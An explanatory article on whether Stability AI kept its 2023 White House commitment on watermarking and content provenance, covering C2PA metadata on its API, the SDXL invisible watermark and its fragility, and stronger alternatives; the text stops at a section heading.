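# Stability AI's watermarking and content-provenance record against its White House commitment

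## What Stability AI promised about marking AI-made content

Stability AI is a London company that builds generative AI models, which produce pictures, video, sound, text or 3D shapes from a user's instructions. It is best known for Stable Diffusion, a family of image models whose development it took over in late 2022. On 12 September 2023 the White House announced that Stability AI and seven other companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, had joined its voluntary AI commitments, a list of eight promises about safety, security and public trust. Commitment 5 covers ways for people to tell that audio or visual content was made by AI. The White House announcement described it as a promise to develop mechanisms "to ensure that users know when content is AI-generated". The text the companies accepted is more hedged, and whether Stability AI has kept its promise depends largely on how that text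 is read.

### Hosted models and downloadable models

Stability AI offers its models in two ways. Through the hosted API, customers pay to send requests to a model running on servers the company controls, and receive a finished file. With open weights, the company publishes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. Some models are available both ways. Stability AI released the image model SDXL 1.0 through the API and as a download on the same day, and wrote in *Announcing SDXL 1.0* that a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory should be enough to run it.

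Stability AI has far more control over marking when it runs a model on its own servers than when it releases the weights. On its servers, it handles every file between generation and delivery, so it can mark each one. The customer cannot switch this off, but can tamper with the file afterwards. With open weights, other people generate files on their own computers. Stability AI can put a marking step into the reference code, the example software it publishes with a model, but whoever runs the code can delete the step or use different software. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, drew the same contrast for safeguards in general, writing that an API provider can filter requests, restrict outputs, watch for misuse and cut users off, but that these things get harder once the weights are released. In its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely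 Available Model Weights* (2024), a submission to the US government, Stability AI likewise wrote that upstream developers "may have limited visibility or control over downstream activity".

There are also two main kinds of mark. Provenance metadata is stored in the same file as the picture or sound and records where the content came from. The leading standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and metadata that follows the standard is known publicly as Content Credentials. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes these as tamper-evident, machine-readable labels. A cryptographic signature lets software detect any change to the record, but it does not stop anyone from removing the record altogether. An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or the sound itself, which software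 can detect. OpenAI, which uses both, says on its help pages that metadata can carry more detail but is sometimes removed by platforms, editing tools and file conversions, whereas a watermark is inside the content. A screenshot, for example, copies a picture's pixels but not its metadata.

### The four parts of commitment 5

Stability AI accepted the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Under commitment 5, companies agree to "develop and deploy" mechanisms that let users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. The commitment does not cover text, so it does not apply to Stability AI's language models.

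The central duty is to provide "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". A company may therefore use metadata alone and leave the pixels unchanged. The method must be robust, but the White House did not define "robust", so it is hard to know whether a label that disappears in a routine file conversion would qualify.

Companies also promise to build tools or APIs that can check whether a picture, video or recording came from their own system. A newspaper's picture desk, for example, can't check for a hidden watermark without software that can read it. The White House did not specify who must have access to the tool, or whether it must be free.

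The mark should identify the service or model that made the file, but it need not identify the user. A label with only the words "made with AI" would fall short of this, although the White House used "should" here, which is weaker than the "will" it used for the detection tools.

In the last part, signatories pledge to work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", toward a technical framework for distinguishing AI-made content from content made by people. A company could satisfy this by participating steadily in standards work, even if it marked none of its content.

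*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the item differently. Its scoring rubric has one indicator each for audio marking, visual marking, detection tools and standards work, but none for the identifier.

### Which models fall within scope

A scope clause near the top of the document limits commitments that mention particular models to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". In Commitment 5, the sentence about marks includes this limit through the phrase "publicly available systems within scope". The sentences about detection tools and standards work contain no such phrase, so one could argue that those two duties apply to a company however powerful its models are.

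Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, had signed an earlier version in July. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) worded commitment 5 the same way but covered only models beyond the industry frontier, with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the example for images. CNAS (2023) read that version as excluding any system no more capable than GPT-4, then the best general-purpose model, and probably narrow-purpose systems as well. Under the September version, a new model from a firm like Stability AI, which specialises in a few media, is covered if it is more capable than the firm's own earlier models, even if it is behind OpenAI's.

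The clause does not specify whether "current" means current in September 2023 or at the time of each new release. The clause covers more models under the first reading, as the company's release history shows.

SDXL 1.0 is the obvious baseline for images. Stability AI launched it on 26 July 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI launches text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 on Amazon Bedrock* (2023). That was about seven weeks before the pledge, and the company called it the "latest and most advanced" of its image models. Because SDXL 1.0 is the baseline, it falls outside the pledge's scope.

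Stability AI next announced an early preview of Stable Diffusion 3 on 22 February 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Stability AI announces early preview of Stable Diffusion 3 text-to-image model*, 2024). It then offered the model through its API and described it on its homepage, *Activating humanity's potential through generative AI*, as "our most advanced image model yet". By that description, the model falls within the scope of the commitment.

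Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the first downloadable version, came out on 12 June 2024, a date that SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases SD3 Medium* (2024) confirms. In *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, Stability AI called it its most advanced *open* image model, while it kept the Large and Ultra versions on its own services. Medium looks like an advance on SDXL, but probably not on the best model the company had by that June.

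Stable Diffusion 3.5 raises no such doubt. The Decoder's *Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with lower VRAM requirements* (2024) dates the announcement to 22 October 2024 and the smaller Medium version to 29 October. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, Stability AI called the new models its "most powerful models yet", described the 8.1-billion-parameter Large version as the strongest in the family, and released the weights for download. Large passes the power test on either reading of "current", so it is the clearest case of how commitment 5 applies to a downloadable model.

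Video and sound models raise a different difficulty because the White House did not say how to compare power across media. Stability AI released Stable Video Diffusion on 21 November 2023, according to Cujobay's *Stable Video Diffusion Unveiled by Stability AI* (2023), a short product notice; ETCentric's *Stability Introduces GenAI Video Model* (2023) followed six days later. Stable Video Diffusion was the company's first video model, so there was no earlier one to compare it with. One could argue that this generator of four-second clips is "overall more powerful" than SDXL, since it builds on Stable Diffusion and adds motion, but the White House document does not settle the question. Stability AI also released it as a research preview and wrote in *Introducing Stable Video Diffusion* that it was "not intended for real-world or commercial applications". The public could still download the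 weights, and commitment 5 contains no exception for research releases.

Stable Audio, the company's first music and sound product, has the same problem in a more awkward form. Stability AI (2023) launched it on 13 September 2023, one day after the White House announcement, as a web service. Its successors are easier to rank against one another:

- Stable Audio 2.0 arrived on 3 April 2024, by the account in Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI's Stable Audio update enables full-length song production*. It made complete tracks of up to three minutes, a clear advance on the first version.
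- Stable Audio Open, a downloadable model, followed on 5 June 2024. It produced at most 47 seconds, as SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI debuts open version of its Stable Audio music generator tool* (2024) noted, so a moving baseline would probably exclude it.
- Stable Audio 3.0 came out on 20 May 2026, with three of its four models as open weights, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*. eWeek's *Stability AI Releases Stable Audio 3.0 for Longer AI Songs* puts the downloadable Medium model's limit at six minutes and 20 seconds, more than twice that of version 2.0. The Large model is available only through the API or to enterprises that host it themselves.

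The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0* reports that the company has shifted its focus from images toward sound, so its audio models matter more now than they did at the signing. Wang and colleagues avoided most of these questions by scoring each company on its flagship model, though they acknowledged that other models might also be in scope.

### Other limits in the text

Even for a model in scope, the duty to mark covers only systems that a company introduces after "the watermarking system is developed". Companies therefore don't have to add marking to older models, which would achieve little for open weights anyway because other people already have copies. But a company that spent years developing its marking system would not have to mark content in the meantime. The document also leaves unclear whether a marking system that works only in a company's API counts as "developed"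 for its downloadable models. Stability AI could not simply copy the C2PA signing step from its API into public code, because a signature is useful only while the company keeps its signing key secret.

The White House also exempted content that is "readily distinguishable from reality", along with content designed to be recognisable as the company's own AI output, such as the default voice of an assistant. The exemption is awkward for image generators because it applies to content, not models. Stability AI promoted SDXL for both photorealism and virtually any art style, so the same model can produce a fake news photograph, which commitment 5 covers, and a cartoon dragon, which it presumably does not. Marking everything would be a simple solution. It is unclear how the exemption applies to instrumental music.

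The companies intend the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House did not specify whose regulations would count, or who decides whether they cover the same issues. Wang and colleagues point out that after the change of president, the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the companies' commitments.

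### Whether downloadable weights count

The largest uncertainty is whether "publicly available systems" includes downloadable model weights. In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI says that files from its API carry signed metadata, but that it has not implemented provenance during generation for its openly released models. That omission falls short of its White House commitment only if the phrase covers downloadable weights.

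The broad reading follows ordinary English, in which a model that anyone can download is publicly available. The US government used the words this way within months. In February 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, wrote of "large, publicly-available models" and named Stability AI among their makers. In its reply to the agency, Stability AI defined "open" models as those with publicly available parameters. The commitment's wording also supports this reading a little, since the mark should identify "the service or model" behind a file, and mentioning models would be odd if the commitment covered only services.

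The narrow reading depends on the difference between a system and a model. In the same reply to the NTIA, Stability AI argued that a model is only one part of a generative AI system, and that someone must host it and build it into an application before it is much use. On that view, the person who downloads the weights creates the system and becomes responsible for marking its output. The preamble of the September document offers some support, since it recognises that AI actors have different responsibilities "depending on their roles in the AI development lifecycle", a sentence missing from the July version. And in *Stable Safety*, its public page on safety practice, the company describes its authenticity standards as covering content from its "hosted services".

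Both arguments have weaknesses. Stability AI usually publishes its weights with working code that turns a prompt into a picture, and the two together look a lot like a system. A company cannot guarantee marks on files that it never sees, but Commitment 5 may not require that. A company could build marking into what it releases and accept that some users will remove it. In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, a separate pledge announced in April 2024, Stability AI undertook to include provenance by default in any image or video "that our models output". That pledge does not settle how to read the White House text, but its wording is not limited to hosted services.

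### No deadline, report or penalty

Stability AI could hold to the narrow reading without ever having to defend it. The White House announced that the companies had chosen to undertake the commitments "immediately", but commitment 5 sets no deadline for a mark or a detection tool, and there is no penalty for missing it. Commitment 6 calls for public reports on what models can do and where they fail, but not on marking, and Wang and colleagues found no means of public verification for any of the other seven commitments. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, who reviewed the July version in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), saw the Federal Trade Commission as one possible source of legal pressure, because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices and has in the past treated a company's broken public promises as grounds for doing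 so.

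## What the company's own statements say about its API

Since May 2023, four months before the pledge, Stability AI has published several documents describing how it marks files from its hosted API. It has consistently described signed metadata. It has been much less consistent about an invisible watermark, which it announced in November 2023 and was apparently still "investigating" the following summer.

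### From "implementing" to "integrated"

In a letter of 13 May to the leaders of a Senate subcommittee, Stability AI (2023) wrote that it was implementing content authenticity standards, and that images from its hosted services "can include metadata" showing that AI helped make them. *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, its statement to a House subcommittee the same month, also said the company was "implementing" the standards for its hosted applications. Footnotes in both documents named C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), the Adobe-led group that promotes Content Credentials. The company had therefore begun work on metadata before it joined the White House commitments. However, "can include" is a cautious phrase, and the company did not tell either subcommittee how many of its images carried the metadata.

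Stability AI made a stronger claim in early November 2023, about seven weeks after the pledge, when it wrote in a post mostly about new image products that it had "integrated Content Credentials and invisible watermarking" for images generated through its API. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive, told VentureBeat that adding both was the responsible thing to do. The reporter was less definite about the timing, writing in one passage that the company "will integrate" the watermark and in another that it "is now integrating" it. Before the end of the year, Ben Brooks, the company's head of public policy, wrote in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that "we apply imperceptible watermarks and content provenance metadata" to images made through its interfaces.

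As of November 2026, Stability AI still wrote on its safety page that it was "implementing" the standards for its hosted services. The company probably hasn't updated the sentence, which closely follows one in the House statement of May 2023, so it is weak evidence of whether the work was still unfinished three and a half years later.

### How C2PA signing works

Suppose a customer asks the API for a photorealistic picture of a flooded street. Once the model has produced the picture, software on the company's servers adds a C2PA record:

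1. It writes statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. C2PA describes one type that lists actions, such as creating or editing the picture, and another specifically for disclosing the use of AI.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash, so including the hash ties the record to this particular picture.
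3. It signs the assertions and the hash with a private key that only the company holds. It also attaches a certificate, which links the matching public key to the company's name.
4. It stores the whole package, known as a manifest, inside the file.

Anyone can then check the file with free software, such as the Content Credentials Verify website. The software recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one, tests the signature with the public key, and checks whether the certificate is on its list of recognised ones. If someone has edited the image but left the old manifest in place, the hashes no longer match and the check fails.

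*C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs*, a help page from the rival image company Black Forest Labs, says that a successful check of one of the company's files confirms that the certificate is recognised, the file matches its hash, Black Forest Labs signed it, and somebody declared it AI-generated at signing. The signature shows who made that declaration but does not prove that it is true. This is a minor worry when a company labels its own output, because it has little reason to pass off a real photograph as AI-made.

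Stability AI's API can also erase objects from an uploaded photograph, replace its background or enlarge it. These edited photographs are harder to label than fully generated images because they are not AI-generated in the same way. A C2PA record can show that an image was edited and identify the region that AI changed. Stability AI has reported only that it tags media "generated through our API", without explaining how it labels edits.

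### Why the record disappears

When a website shrinks an uploaded picture or a program converts a PNG to a JPEG, the software writes a new file, which has no manifest unless someone designed the software to copy it. As with a screenshot, the manifest can be lost without anyone trying to hide anything.

The signature can expose an altered record, but it can't help once the record is gone. A picture of a flooded street with no Content Credentials may therefore be a genuine photograph, an API picture that lost its manifest when someone posted it, a picture someone made at home with Stable Diffusion 3.5, or the output of another firm's model. A valid credential, by contrast, is strong evidence of origin, because a forger would need the company's private key.

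Although metadata is hard to forge, it is easily lost, so relying on it alone is hard to reconcile with a promise of "robust" provenance. An invisible watermark would have helped in cases where the metadata was lost.

### What the 2025 transparency report covers

Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, is the most detailed public account of marking on the API. The company had promised such reports under its child-safety pledge, and this one does not mention the White House commitments. According to the company, images, video and WAV audio from the API carry metadata indicating that a generative AI tool produced them. The metadata includes the model's name and version number, which commitment 5 asks for in an identifier. These details are also useful in practice because the API has redirected requests for Stable Diffusion 3 to the equivalent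 3.5 models since 17 April 2025, so the model a customer asked for may not be the one that made the image.

Stability AI listed the missing provenance in its openly released models among "areas that require further work". This bears on the dispute over whether commitment 5 covers downloadable weights. If the company believed that marking was solely the downloader's job, it had little reason to list the omission among its own unfinished work. But it was writing about its broader child-safety pledge, so it was not conceding that the White House text applies.

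The record is least certain for audio. *StabilityAI REST API*, Stability AI's technical specification for developers, shows that the API can return audio as MP3 or WAV. The company claimed tagging only for WAV files. It named no formats when it described tagging images, which suggests that it specified WAV deliberately and that its MP3 files were unmarked. If that is still true, a customer can get an unmarked track by requesting an MP3, the more common format for sharing music.

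The claim about audio is also out of date. The 2025 report, the company's only detailed account of marking, described the API's WAV audio as "focused on sound effects and instrument riffs". The API now offers compositions of up to six minutes from Stable Audio 3.0, the company's most advanced audio model. The report doesn't cover that model, which came out more than a year after the reporting period ended. In the specification, Stability AI describes the model's length limit, sound quality and training data, but not how it marks the output.

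The company's 2025 claim covers video, but the specification, as of November 2026, groups the API's services under images, audio and 3D, with no group for video. The claim may therefore describe a service that customers can no longer buy there. The API does offer 3D objects, but the company did not list them among the files it tags. It is debatable whether a 3D object is "visual content" under commitment 5.

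A newer report could clear up much of this. Stability AI's child-safety pledge committed it to publishing transparency reports annually from 2025, and its safety page still refers to "our annual Transparency Report", but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared.

### What happened to the invisible watermark

The first sign of a change came in Stability AI's 2024 reply to Senator Mark Warner. That February, the company had signed the Munich accord, in which technology companies promised to combat deceptive AI content in elections. Warner asked the signatories in May what they had done, and published their replies on 7 August with a release from his office, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024). According to a later summary by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute in New York, Stability AI reported using Content Credentials on content from its API but was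 "investigating ways to implement imperceptible watermarks" there.

If that summary is accurate, Stability AI was investigating in 2024 something it had said was in place in 2023. The wording is the Brennan Center's, though, and may simplify a more subtle answer, such as one about a better watermark or a watermark for video. Stability AI's child-safety pledge of April 2024 mentions only "considering incorporating watermarking". This is consistent with the summary but shows little about Stability AI's own systems, because other companies signed the same principles.

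After that, the company's account no longer mentions the watermark. Stability AI has no entry in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), where signatories described their work up to September. The Brennan Center (2025) asked companies to list "the specific actions" they had taken on the White House and election pledges. Its summary of Stability AI's reply mentions Content Credentials through the API, but no watermark.

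In its 2025 transparency report, the company described only C2PA marking. It wrote that it had "found challenges with other types of watermarking solutions (non-C2PA)", which had degraded the quality of its images. The wording confusingly treats C2PA metadata as a kind of watermark. A user had already reported visible flaws from the watermark in SDXL's open code, in *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*. Stability AI did not say which watermarks it had tried, how much they degraded the images, or whether API customers ever received the affected images.

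The simplest explanation is that the company turned the watermark on in late 2023 and later removed it because it damaged picture quality. That fits both Brooks's statement and the 2025 remark. The company may also have announced the feature too early and never got it past testing. That would fit VentureBeat's phrase "will integrate", but it would mean Brooks gave senators a false account. Or the watermark may have been lost in a change of systems. In March 2024 Stability AI was building a new version of its API as the main service and maintaining the older versions without adding features, and a watermark on an older version may not have carried over. No public evidence confirms any of these explanations.

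Dropping the watermark would not by itself break commitment 5, since metadata alone can satisfy it, but it would remove the mark that might have survived a screenshot. The company does not appear to have announced any change, so a newsroom relying on the November 2023 post could still assume that API images contain a hidden watermark.

### Checking whether a file came from Stability AI

Stability AI does not appear to offer a detection tool of its own, although commitment 5 calls for one. The company illustrated its metadata with a screenshot from the CAI's public interface in its May 2023 letter to the Senate subcommittee. A year later, according to the Brennan Center, it was "still investigating content detection methods". Its API specification has service groups for generating, editing and enlarging images, but none for verifying them. OpenAI has a public page that searches an uploaded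 image or sound file for its metadata and watermark, and offers the same check through an API.

Stability AI seems to rely on public C2PA checkers instead. There is a reasonable case for this, since a shared checker can show that Stability AI signed a file and saves picture desks from trying a different website for every AI company. But the White House text says that companies will develop tools, and the CAI built this one. Stability AI also says it seals the metadata with "a cryptographic Stability AI certificate", but does not name the issuer. If public checkers do not recognise the issuer, they can confirm that the file is unchanged but not who signed it.

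The larger problem is that a C2PA checker can only read a manifest that is still attached to the file. To recognise a picture that has lost its manifest, Stability AI would need another method, such as a watermark with a decoder or a database of fingerprints of everything its API has produced. Public checkers probably serve the purpose of commitment 5 only for files from the API that still have their manifests.

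### How far the company's word goes

Several outside documents repeat these claims without testing them, so their only source for the claims is the company. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress review for the child-safety group Thorn, links to Stability AI's transparency report and states that Thorn had not independently confirmed, investigated or audited what companies reported. The Brennan Center's summaries are also based on what companies wrote to it and to Senator Warner.

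There is little reason to doubt Stability AI's admission that its open models lack provenance, since the company gained nothing by making it. A customer can easily test its claim about API images by generating a picture with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for 6.5 credits and opening it in a public checker. The same test would show within minutes whether an MP3 carries a provenance record. But a few test files could not show how reliably the company signs its output or how often the record survives posting on a large platform, and Stability AI has published no figures on either.

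The 2023 watermark is harder to check now. Unless the company explains what happened, an outsider would need images saved from the API at the time and a decoder for whatever watermark it used.

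## The watermark in the open code and how easily it was lost

The watermark in Stable Diffusion's downloadable code is much easier to examine than the one Stability AI announced for its API, because the software for adding and reading it is public. Stability AI included it in the code for SDXL in the summer of 2023, before joining the White House commitments. The code it published for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 after joining adds no watermark.

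### How the watermark works

The model itself plays no part in the marking. It finishes the picture first, and the reference code then passes that picture to a separate open-source library called invisible-watermark. The library uses a method called DWT-DCT, after two standard mathematical transforms. In outline:

1. The discrete wavelet transform (DWT) separates the broad shapes in the picture from the fine detail.
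2. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes small blocks of the result as sums of wave patterns, some changing slowly across the block and others quickly. Each pattern has a number for its strength.
3. The library moves some of these numbers slightly, to one set of values for a 1 and another for a 0, until they encode a fixed message.
4. It reverses both transforms, which gives an ordinary picture that should look the same as before.

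A detector repeats the first two steps, reads the bits and counts how many agree with the expected message. For SDXL, Stability AI chose a 48-bit message at random and uses it for every image, so the message can identify the software but not a particular user or picture.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, describe frequency methods like this one as more robust than methods that alter pixels directly, but also as needing more computation. They also write that Stability AI integrates invisible watermarks in some of its models, but the watermark is in the code published alongside the model. Someone who downloads only the weights and runs them with other software gets a model without a watermark.

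The public code also makes the mark easy to forge. Anyone can use the same library to write SDXL's message into a genuine photograph, a risk Stability AI warned its detector's users about. A match is therefore much weaker evidence of origin than a valid C2PA signature.

### Which releases included it

The reference scripts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 added an invisible watermark to images so that viewers could identify them as machine-made. Qodo, which makes software-testing tools, describes a test in the Stable Diffusion 2 repository that looks for a 136-bit DWT-DCT message.

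SDXL used the same watermarking method as versions 1 and 2 but embedded a different message. In the notes to its code, Stability AI's *generative-models* (2023), the company wrote that images generated with the code carry an invisible watermark that differs from the one in those versions. It also supplied a script for detecting the new watermark. This is the closest Stability AI has come to the detection tool that commitment 5 calls for, but the script recognises only this watermark and the user has to run it from a command line. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, copied the marking step into diffusers, its widely used library for running them.

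Two models that Stability AI released after the pledge, SDXL Turbo and Stable Video Diffusion, also use the *generative-models* code. The company's watermark notice mentions only images, so it does not show that the video code marks its output.

The newer code has no watermarking step. Stability AI published *Stable Diffusion 3 Micro-Reference Implementation* (2024) to help partner organisations run that model, and followed it in October 2024 with code that handles both Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. The 25 November 2024 copy of the main script, *sd3_infer.py* (2024), turns the model's output into pixels and saves the picture as a PNG file without adding a watermark or loading the watermarking library. The company's guide to the code, *Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024), lists what each file does and does not mention a watermark.

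Reading the script cannot rule out a watermark hidden in the model's parameters, but one is very unlikely because the company has admitted that its open models lack provenance during generation. So Stability AI supplied a watermark with SDXL, which the pledge does not cover, but none with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the downloadable model that most clearly meets the pledge's power test. The company does not appear to have explained the change, but it later complained that watermarks harmed image quality, which may be the reason.

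### Losing the watermark without trying

Even where the code included the watermarking step, it was optional in practice. *The Stable Signature*, a 2023 paper by Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues from Meta and the French research institute Inria, cites Stable Diffusion as an example of this weakness, because anyone could remove its watermark by disabling a single line of the source code.

Most people did not need to touch the code, because many ran Stable Diffusion through interfaces written by others, such as InvokeAI, a free program for generating and editing images. According to InvokeAI's *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, last updated on the day SDXL 1.0 came out, the program "does not apply watermarking to images by default". Users could therefore be unaware that Stability AI's own code would have watermarked their images.

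InvokeAI offered an optional watermark and encouraged people to turn it on if they planned to post their images online. It said it was concerned that AI-generated pictures would contaminate later models' training data. The watermark uses the same DWT-DCT method to write the word "InvokeAI" into the picture. This identifies the interface rather than the model, and Stability AI's detector would miss it because it checks for a different message.

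On the model page *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, Stability AI itself recommended ComfyUI, another independent interface, for running the model locally through a visual program, and listed diffusers and its own code for programmers. In the Hugging Face discussion of SDXL's watermark, one participant suspected that the marking step might not run in ComfyUI, though nobody there reported testing it. The same person noted that ComfyUI by default saves the settings used to make a picture in the PNG file. These settings happen to provide a useful record of the picture's origin, but they are unsigned and as easy to lose as other metadata.

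Some users also had honest reasons to avoid the mark. A master's student in the discussion was using generated pictures to train an image classifier and worried that a hidden pattern in all of them would distort the results.

### How well it survived editing

Fernandez and colleagues measured the watermark's bit match, the share of hidden bits that a detector reads back correctly. They marked 5,000 generated images with 48-bit messages and then edited them in several ways. Without any editing, the detector recovered 86% of the bits on average, or about 41 of 48, which is plenty for detection. The result collapsed once they changed the images:

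- Cropping to a tenth of the original area reduced the bit match to 52%.
- Doubling the brightness reduced it to 51%.
- A milder combination (cropping to half the area, raising the brightness by half and saving as a fairly high-quality JPEG) also left 51%.

Guessing gives 50%, so each of these edits effectively erased the watermark. Cropping to a tenth is severe, but the combined edit is close to what someone might do before posting a picture.

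Fernandez and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their results call for some caution, but the supplement to *The Stable Signature* (2023) confirms that they tested the same library that Stable Diffusion uses. Their test images were 512 by 512 pixels, a quarter as many pixels as in a typical SDXL image, so the exact percentages may not apply to SDXL.

Users' informal tests broadly agree with the paper. One participant in the Hugging Face discussion *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images* reported that JPEG compression could cut the share of matching bits from 85% to 56%. In a batch of ten unedited pictures of dogs, some matched on only 27 of 48 bits. The same person later ran SDXL again through diffusers and found that almost every image matched on all 48 bits, while images from Hugging Face's hosted SDXL service mostly matched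 on only 21.

Interpreting these counts requires knowing how an unmarked picture would score. Suppose that each bit the detector reads from such a picture has an even chance of matching the expected bit. The average score would then be 24 out of 48. The chance of exactly *k* matches is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 48, divided by 2 to the power of 48. Adding up the chances for 27 through 48 matches shows that about 24% of unmarked pictures would score at least 27 by luck.

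| User's test | Bits matched, out of 48 | Chance that an unmarked image scores at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Before JPEG compression | about 41 | about 1 in 3 million |
| After JPEG compression | about 27 | 24% |
| Weakest images in the first batch | 27 | 24% |
| Most images in the later run | 48 | about 1 in 280 trillion |
| Most images from the hosted service | 21 | 84% |

A score of 27 is thus no evidence of a watermark. Stability AI's detector reports no watermark at 27 matches or fewer, an uncertain result from 28 to 33, and a likely watermark at 34 or more. The coin-flip model is only an approximation, because real pictures can push the detector toward particular bits. In Stability AI's test of 10,000 images, 0.02% of real pictures scored 34 or 35, about a tenth of the share expected from coin flips.

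The hosted service's score of 21 could mean that Hugging Face left out the marking step or that compression destroyed the mark before the pictures reached the user. Either way, a detector could not have identified those pictures. The participant also checked images from public demonstration pages on Hugging Face and found no watermark in any of them.

The first batch of unedited images did much worse than the later run, although both used the same model and the same kind of prompt. The user did not explain the difference. A software fault or a mistake in the first test could have caused it, so the result is weaker evidence than the paper's figures.

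### Visible flaws

The discussion began with a user comparing two pictures of a burger and fries, one with the watermark and one without. Both were generated with SDXL 0.9, the preview version, from the same prompt and random starting point. The user complained that the watermarked picture showed small pixel artifacts when zoomed in. Another participant reported red dots. In a separate discussion, *pink or green/orange dots in generated images*, a user of SDXL-Lightning, a faster model derived from SDXL, found that coloured dots disappeared with the watermark off. Someone else using the same model saw no dots and wondered whether a newer version of diffusers had already fixed them.

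Of the five methods that Fernandez and colleagues compared, the DWT-DCT watermark left pictures closest to their unmarked versions on the paper's general measure of image change. But that measure averages over the whole picture, so it can miss a few bright dots on a smooth background, which people notice straight away. The complaints make Stability AI's concern about quality believable, but they do not show that every watermark would have had the same problem.

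### Whether a stronger watermark was available

Ordinary edits destroyed the old watermark, and other software could leave it out. A better library could have fixed only the first problem. HiDDeN, a 2018 method that uses neural networks to write and read the message, still got at least 97% of the bits right after each of the main edits in the paper's comparison. But it also added the mark after generation, so an interface like InvokeAI could have skipped it just as easily.

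A participant in the Hugging Face discussion suggested switching to Tree-Ring. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that hides a pattern of rings in the frequencies of the random noise from which a diffusion model builds a picture. The model then generates the picture as usual. To check a picture, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate the original noise and looks for the rings. The paper reports that the mark is far more robust than earlier methods against cropping, rotation and similar changes.

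Tree-Ring suits a hosted API better than open weights. Wen and colleagues designed it for a model owner who generates pictures for customers and keeps the watermarking method private. When someone downloads a model, their software supplies the starting noise and can leave out the rings. The published Tree-Ring code also relied on a version of diffusers too old for SDXL.

Fernandez and colleagues' own method, Stable Signature, comes closer to solving the problem for open weights. Image models like Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the picture, which a component called the decoder then turns into pixels. The researchers first trained a separate network to read hidden messages in images even after cropping, resizing and JPEG compression. They then adjusted the decoder until every picture it produced contained a chosen 48-bit message. The adjustment used fewer than 500 images and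 took about a minute on one graphics chip.

The decoder produces pictures that already contain the message, so there is no separate marking step to leave out. A user who loaded the model into ComfyUI or InvokeAI with its supplied decoder would get marked images without doing anything extra. The mark also survived editing much better. The bit match was 99% for unedited images, 95% after the severe crop and 92% after the combined edit. At a threshold that would wrongly flag one ordinary image in a billion, the detector caught 99% of unedited images and 65% of those with the combined edit.

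Meta presented Stable Signature as a way to recognise images from open-source models, and released the code. IMATAG, a company that sells watermarking, later applied a refined version to Stability AI's SDXL Turbo model. IMATAG has a commercial interest, so its demonstration is not a neutral test of quality or robustness, but it shows that the approach could work with Stability AI's technology.

Researchers later removed Stable Signature's watermark by training the decoder further, while keeping the pictures' visual quality. The method works best if the company keeps the detector private, since anyone with a copy can use it to erase or forge marks. Stability AI could have kept the detector private by running it on its own servers and letting people upload pictures to check.

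A marked decoder also helps little if an unmarked one is already available. This would have been a serious problem for SDXL, but Stable Diffusion 3 came with a new decoder that older ones could not simply replace. The model's release in June 2024 was a good opportunity to build a watermark into the weights, and the method had been public for months by then. A determined person could still have removed the watermark, but far fewer people would have lost it by accident. The main open question is whether a watermarked Stable Diffusion 3 would have met the company's standards for image quality. Neither the paper nor IMATAG's demonstration settles this.

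### Whether the licences forbid removal

One participant in the SDXL discussion told another that the licence required the watermark, without citing a clause. But Stability AI released the code for both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 under the MIT License, which lets anyone modify the software, including the watermarking step in the SDXL code, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices.

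The weights have separate licences. SDXL's licence restricts harmful uses of the model, such as exploiting vulnerable groups, and does not appear to mention watermarks. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, Stability AI summarised its Community License as allowing free non-commercial use, free commercial use for companies with annual revenue under $1 million, and ownership of the resulting images. The summary contains no rule about removing marks, but there may be one in the full terms, to which it refers users, or in the company's use policy. Such a rule would make little difference to images from the Stable Diffusion 3.5 reference code, which have no watermark, but would matter more for files from the API, which carry signed metadata.

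## Outside scores, rivals' practice and later rules

Wang and colleagues gave Stability AI three out of four points on commitment 5 in the first comprehensive review of whether companies had kept their White House commitments. The score depends almost entirely on what Stability AI had written about its API. The company's code for Stable Diffusion 3.5, however, adds no mark to the images it makes.

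### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

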